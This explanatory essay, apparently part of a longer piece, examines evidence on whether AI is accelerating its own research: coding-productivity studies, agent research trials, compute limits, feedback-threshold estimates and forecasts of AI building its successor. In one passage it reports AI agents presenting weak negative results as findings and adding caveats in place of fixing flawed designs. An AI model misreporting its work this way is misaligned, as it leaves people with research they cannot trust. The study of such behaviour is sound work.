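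Hanson, Chollet and Thorstad could accept the first premise, and even the third, without expecting an explosion. The dispute is over the second and fourth, which together imply that replacing the slow, fixed human part would fundamentally change the loop. If those two premises are false, replacing it would remove one bottleneck and leave others, such as experiments, factories and the growing difficulty of discoveries. In Yudkowsky's terms, raising k from 0.2 to 0.9 would make a tool eight times as rewarding to improve, but only a k of 1 or more would make the process run away.

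People have already handed one kind of mental work, calculation, to machines. It once took up much of an astronomer's or engineer's time, and computers now do it many millions of times faster. Economic growth did not explode, which fits the view that each replacement exposes another bottleneck. But it also fits Yudkowsky's view, because people still had to decide what to calculate and what to do with the answer.

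The answer may also differ between fields. In software, an AI could write, test and deploy a change with hardly any physical work, so replacing people there might well make the loop fundamentally different from earlier ones, unless the AI ran short of computers for its experiments. In medicine, even an AI far better than human researchers would have to wait for patients to respond to a drug. It might need fewer trials, but nobody knows how many fewer, because human researchers have been part of every earlier loop.

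## What AI tools now do to the pace of research

People have automated more research work in software than in any other field, and several groups have measured the results since 2025. Their figures describe four things: activity, such as the amount of code people write; finished output; the speed of AI progress; and the growth of the economy. A tool can multiply activity but barely change finished output. AI can also improve faster because companies buy more chips. AI speeds up its own improvement only if the extra activity produces better AI sooner than people and chips would have without AI's help.

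### Code written and code shipped

The most dramatic figures come from Anthropic, an AI company, measuring its own work. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it ignores the code's quality. In a March 2026 survey of 130 of the company's research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

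There is good reason to doubt such estimates. In an early 2025 trial, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, randomly assigned whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). In a follow-up trial that began in August 2025, ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include no effect.

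The follow-up probably understates the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One participant avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR therefore thinks AI probably sped developers up by early 2026 but considers the trial very weak evidence of how much. In a separate survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. METR's own staff, who knew about the gap between perceived and measured gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

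Company records avoid the problem of self-reported gains. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm whose technology chief had told them to double their output within a year. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests (proposals to change the shared code) a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the researchers attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Two stricter methods gave an average gain of 14–18%, which wasn't statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers think these methods miss gains that build up with practice.

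This speed left each reviewer at the firm with about twice as many pull requests to check, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but that is a coarse measure of quality. Spending on the main AI tool per pull request rose more than tenfold in nine months. The firm gave its developers unlimited access to AI and encouraged them to use it, so its gains are probably near the upper end of what companies achieved.

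*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how much of the extra code reached users. It uses public records from the code-sharing site GitHub and Microsoft's usage data to compare more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

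| Measure | Output with AI tools, relative to output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both start at 1 and have equal weight, output at that elasticity is

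output = (½·a^(−3) + ½·h^(−3))^(−1/3)

where a is the material that AI supplies and h is human effort. Doubling a raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of a raises it by only 26%, because people still have to deal with it. Agents can also take over some of the later work, so this ceiling is not permanent.

The gains shrink again when the software reaches the public. New apps became more common in three of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, including most of the code that AI laboratories write for research.

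### Experiments and research judgement

AI researchers write code, but they also choose questions, design experiments and decide what the results mean. AI does best when someone else has set a goal and a computer can score the result. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was, so training a full-sized model is unlikely to speed up by a similar amount.

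In another test, Anthropic asked AI agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the solution did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

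In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research tasks that had no scoring rule. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave it to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

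The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws in the research design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the design. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

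The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two questions are also too few to estimate how often agents would fail. Still, Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents can take a whole question and return a useful answer, which is the step that matters most for replacing researchers.

Anthropic has some evidence that its models' research judgement is improving. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour, and had its models suggest a next step for each. Another Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. However, when Anthropic chose 127 moments when the researcher had made a good decision, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The models are getting better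 at avoiding known mistakes, but the test doesn't show that they choose better than researchers overall.

### How fast AI is improving

METR measures the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take a person. That length used to double about every seven months, and according to Anthropic, it now doubles about every four. The measure is nearing its upper limit because the latest models can do most of METR's tasks. Stanford HAI (2026) reports the same problem more widely: tests that were expected to stay difficult for years are becoming too easy within months.

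The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of this by combining many tests into one score. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use it to relate AI progress to its inputs. By their figures, a model's score rises by about 4.5 points each time its effective compute doubles. Effective compute is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so a method that needs half the computing power for the same result counts as a doubling.

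By some estimates, the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, and algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Together these trends imply a gain of about 17 points a year on the index, 10 from more computing power and 7 from better algorithms. AI could therefore improve very quickly without doing any of its own research. If AI tools suddenly doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the index would rise only about 40% faster. Data on training since 2024 are scarce, so the exact split is uncertain.

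In the system card it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration of AI progress that it could attribute to AI. This finding is compatible with smaller gains. It is also compatible with the fourfold estimate from Anthropic's staff if most of their extra output was in work that had not been limiting progress.

The speed of progress alone can't show whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a reproduction number much like Yudkowsky's k. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can be rapid while the number is still below 1.

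### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether AI has reached that point. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Their condition is

r × e × 6.5 > 1

The return to research, r, is the percentage by which algorithms eventually become more efficient when research effort rises by 1%. The gain e is how much one extra point on the Epoch index raises research effort, and the factor 6.5 converts gains in algorithmic efficiency into index points.

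They estimate r by comparing growth rates. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. This is the same quantity as λ ÷ (1 − φ) in the growth models. For the whole US economy, r is only about 0.3 if λ is 1, so the returns to research on AI software seem to be about three times as high as the returns to research in general.

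When r is 1, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency requires twice as much research effort as the last. Each doubling also adds about 4.5 points to the index, so the condition is met if those points make AI useful enough to double research effort. That is an increase of about 15% per point, compounded continuously.

Cunningham and colleagues compare two models to estimate how much AI now adds. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If research productivity rose fourfold between the two releases, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point added about 9% to productivity. This is well short of 15%, which would have raised productivity more than ninefold over 16 points.

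In terms of Yudkowsky's chain reaction, these figures give a k of about 0.56, so a 10% improvement from outside would eventually grow to about 23% and then stop. This feedback loop would be much stronger than an optimising compiler's, but too weak to cause runaway growth.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it covers only people's work, which is one input to research among others. It also refers to Mythos Preview, while the 16 points measure the distance to Opus 4.8. But 9% is an average, and the researchers think the return has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 17%, which is above the threshold.

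The return to research is just as uncertain. The table applies the same calculation to other estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite, assuming that research effort still triples each year. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research (r) | Gain needed per index point |
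|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| Pretraining, as used in the calculation | 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| All of training, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| All of training, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. If progress did not speed up to match, the return to research is lower and the threshold higher. It is reasonable to conclude that the feedback is strengthening but not yet self-sustaining, though better data on any of these numbers could change that conclusion. AI companies hold most of that data, including how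 they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and AI agents.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

The calculation also assumes that AI researchers could make progress without a growing supply of chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 to train the models it released, and nearly all the rest for experiments. If every new idea needs a large experiment, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

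The dispute is about the extent to which better researchers can make up for fewer experiments, perhaps by choosing more promising ones or learning more from small tests. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of the researchers behind the calculation, tried to measure this in an earlier study from how AI companies responded when the relative prices of researchers and computing changed, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could settle much of the question by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and computing, or more cheaply by asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

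Better algorithms may also need larger models to be useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms for pretraining had improved faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the most extreme version with the equation

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company has more computing power. An AI that discovered a decade's worth of algorithms in a month would then have to wait for new chips to benefit from them.

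This pattern might reflect what researchers were looking for. Companies expected to have more computing power every year, so they had good reason to seek methods that work best at large scale. If the supply of chips were fixed, AI researchers could look for methods that use those chips better, but nobody has tested how much they would find.

In its case for rapid progress, Anthropic argues that advances in AI depend mostly on how many experiments people can run and how quickly, and rarely on flashes of genius. If that is right, automating the researchers makes computing power more important, and Anthropic expects computing power to set the pace once AI can build its own successors. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, though, the agents left much of their budget unused, so poor judgement held them back before computing power did.

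### Effects on the economy

So far the gains hardly show in the wider economy. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. That would add about a quarter of a percentage point a year to output growth, whereas Davidson counts growth as explosive when it exceeds 30% a year.

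Output statistics leave out some of the benefit of AI tools. Surveys that ask people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots suggest that users gain considerably more than they pay. But this extra benefit affects the feedback loop only if it helps people do more research or invest more in AI.

Better AI can also speed up AI progress by earning more revenue, which pays for more chips to train still better AI. Revenue at leading AI companies has roughly tripled each year, so this feedback is already happening within the industry. For now, though, the companies pay for much of their research with investors' money. Investors can provide it long before AI raises output, but they can also withdraw it if revenue disappoints. Local opposition is another limit, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

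The industry could also accelerate without the wider economy doing the same. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving code against a fixed test, from the broad abilities that most work requires. AI might improve its own algorithms ever faster and advance quickly in mathematics and programming, but progress much more slowly in fields where checking an answer takes months. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

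### The fast view and the slow view

Anthropic thinks AI development will probably become largely automated, with people still setting directions and judging results. It argues that even if AI never learns to choose good research problems, its present abilities imply compounding acceleration, because each researcher can direct far more work. The productivity figures alone don't establish this, because a fourfold gain could be largely a one-time step, like the gain from printing.

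Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and co-author of *When AI builds itself*, went further in May 2026, giving a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. His best evidence is AI's steep improvement on tasks that computers can score, along with early signs of better research judgement. He has access to information that outsiders lack, but his company benefits if people believe the forecast.

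Forecasters without that stake were more cautious, although METR surveyed them in August 2025, before much of the recent progress. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would start growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually accurate record of predictions, gave it 8%. This question also differs from Clark's, because AI could become able to build its successor without tripling the pace of progress if a shortage of chips or the difficulty of new discoveries held it back.

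The case for slower progress rests on the gap between code and releases, the failures on open-ended research, and the limited supply of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI agents may soon use up the improvements that are easiest to find. For example, a program that uses its chips at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. Progress would then speed up only briefly, unless AI also learns to make the harder improvements. Much of the progress in algorithms may also have come from better training data, and some of those gains, such as filtering out poor text, can be made only once.

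Neither side can assume that today's limits will last. Human review slows software releases now, but Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused past failures of its website. Agents that couldn't finish a research paper in the summer of 2026 may do better with the next model, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models.
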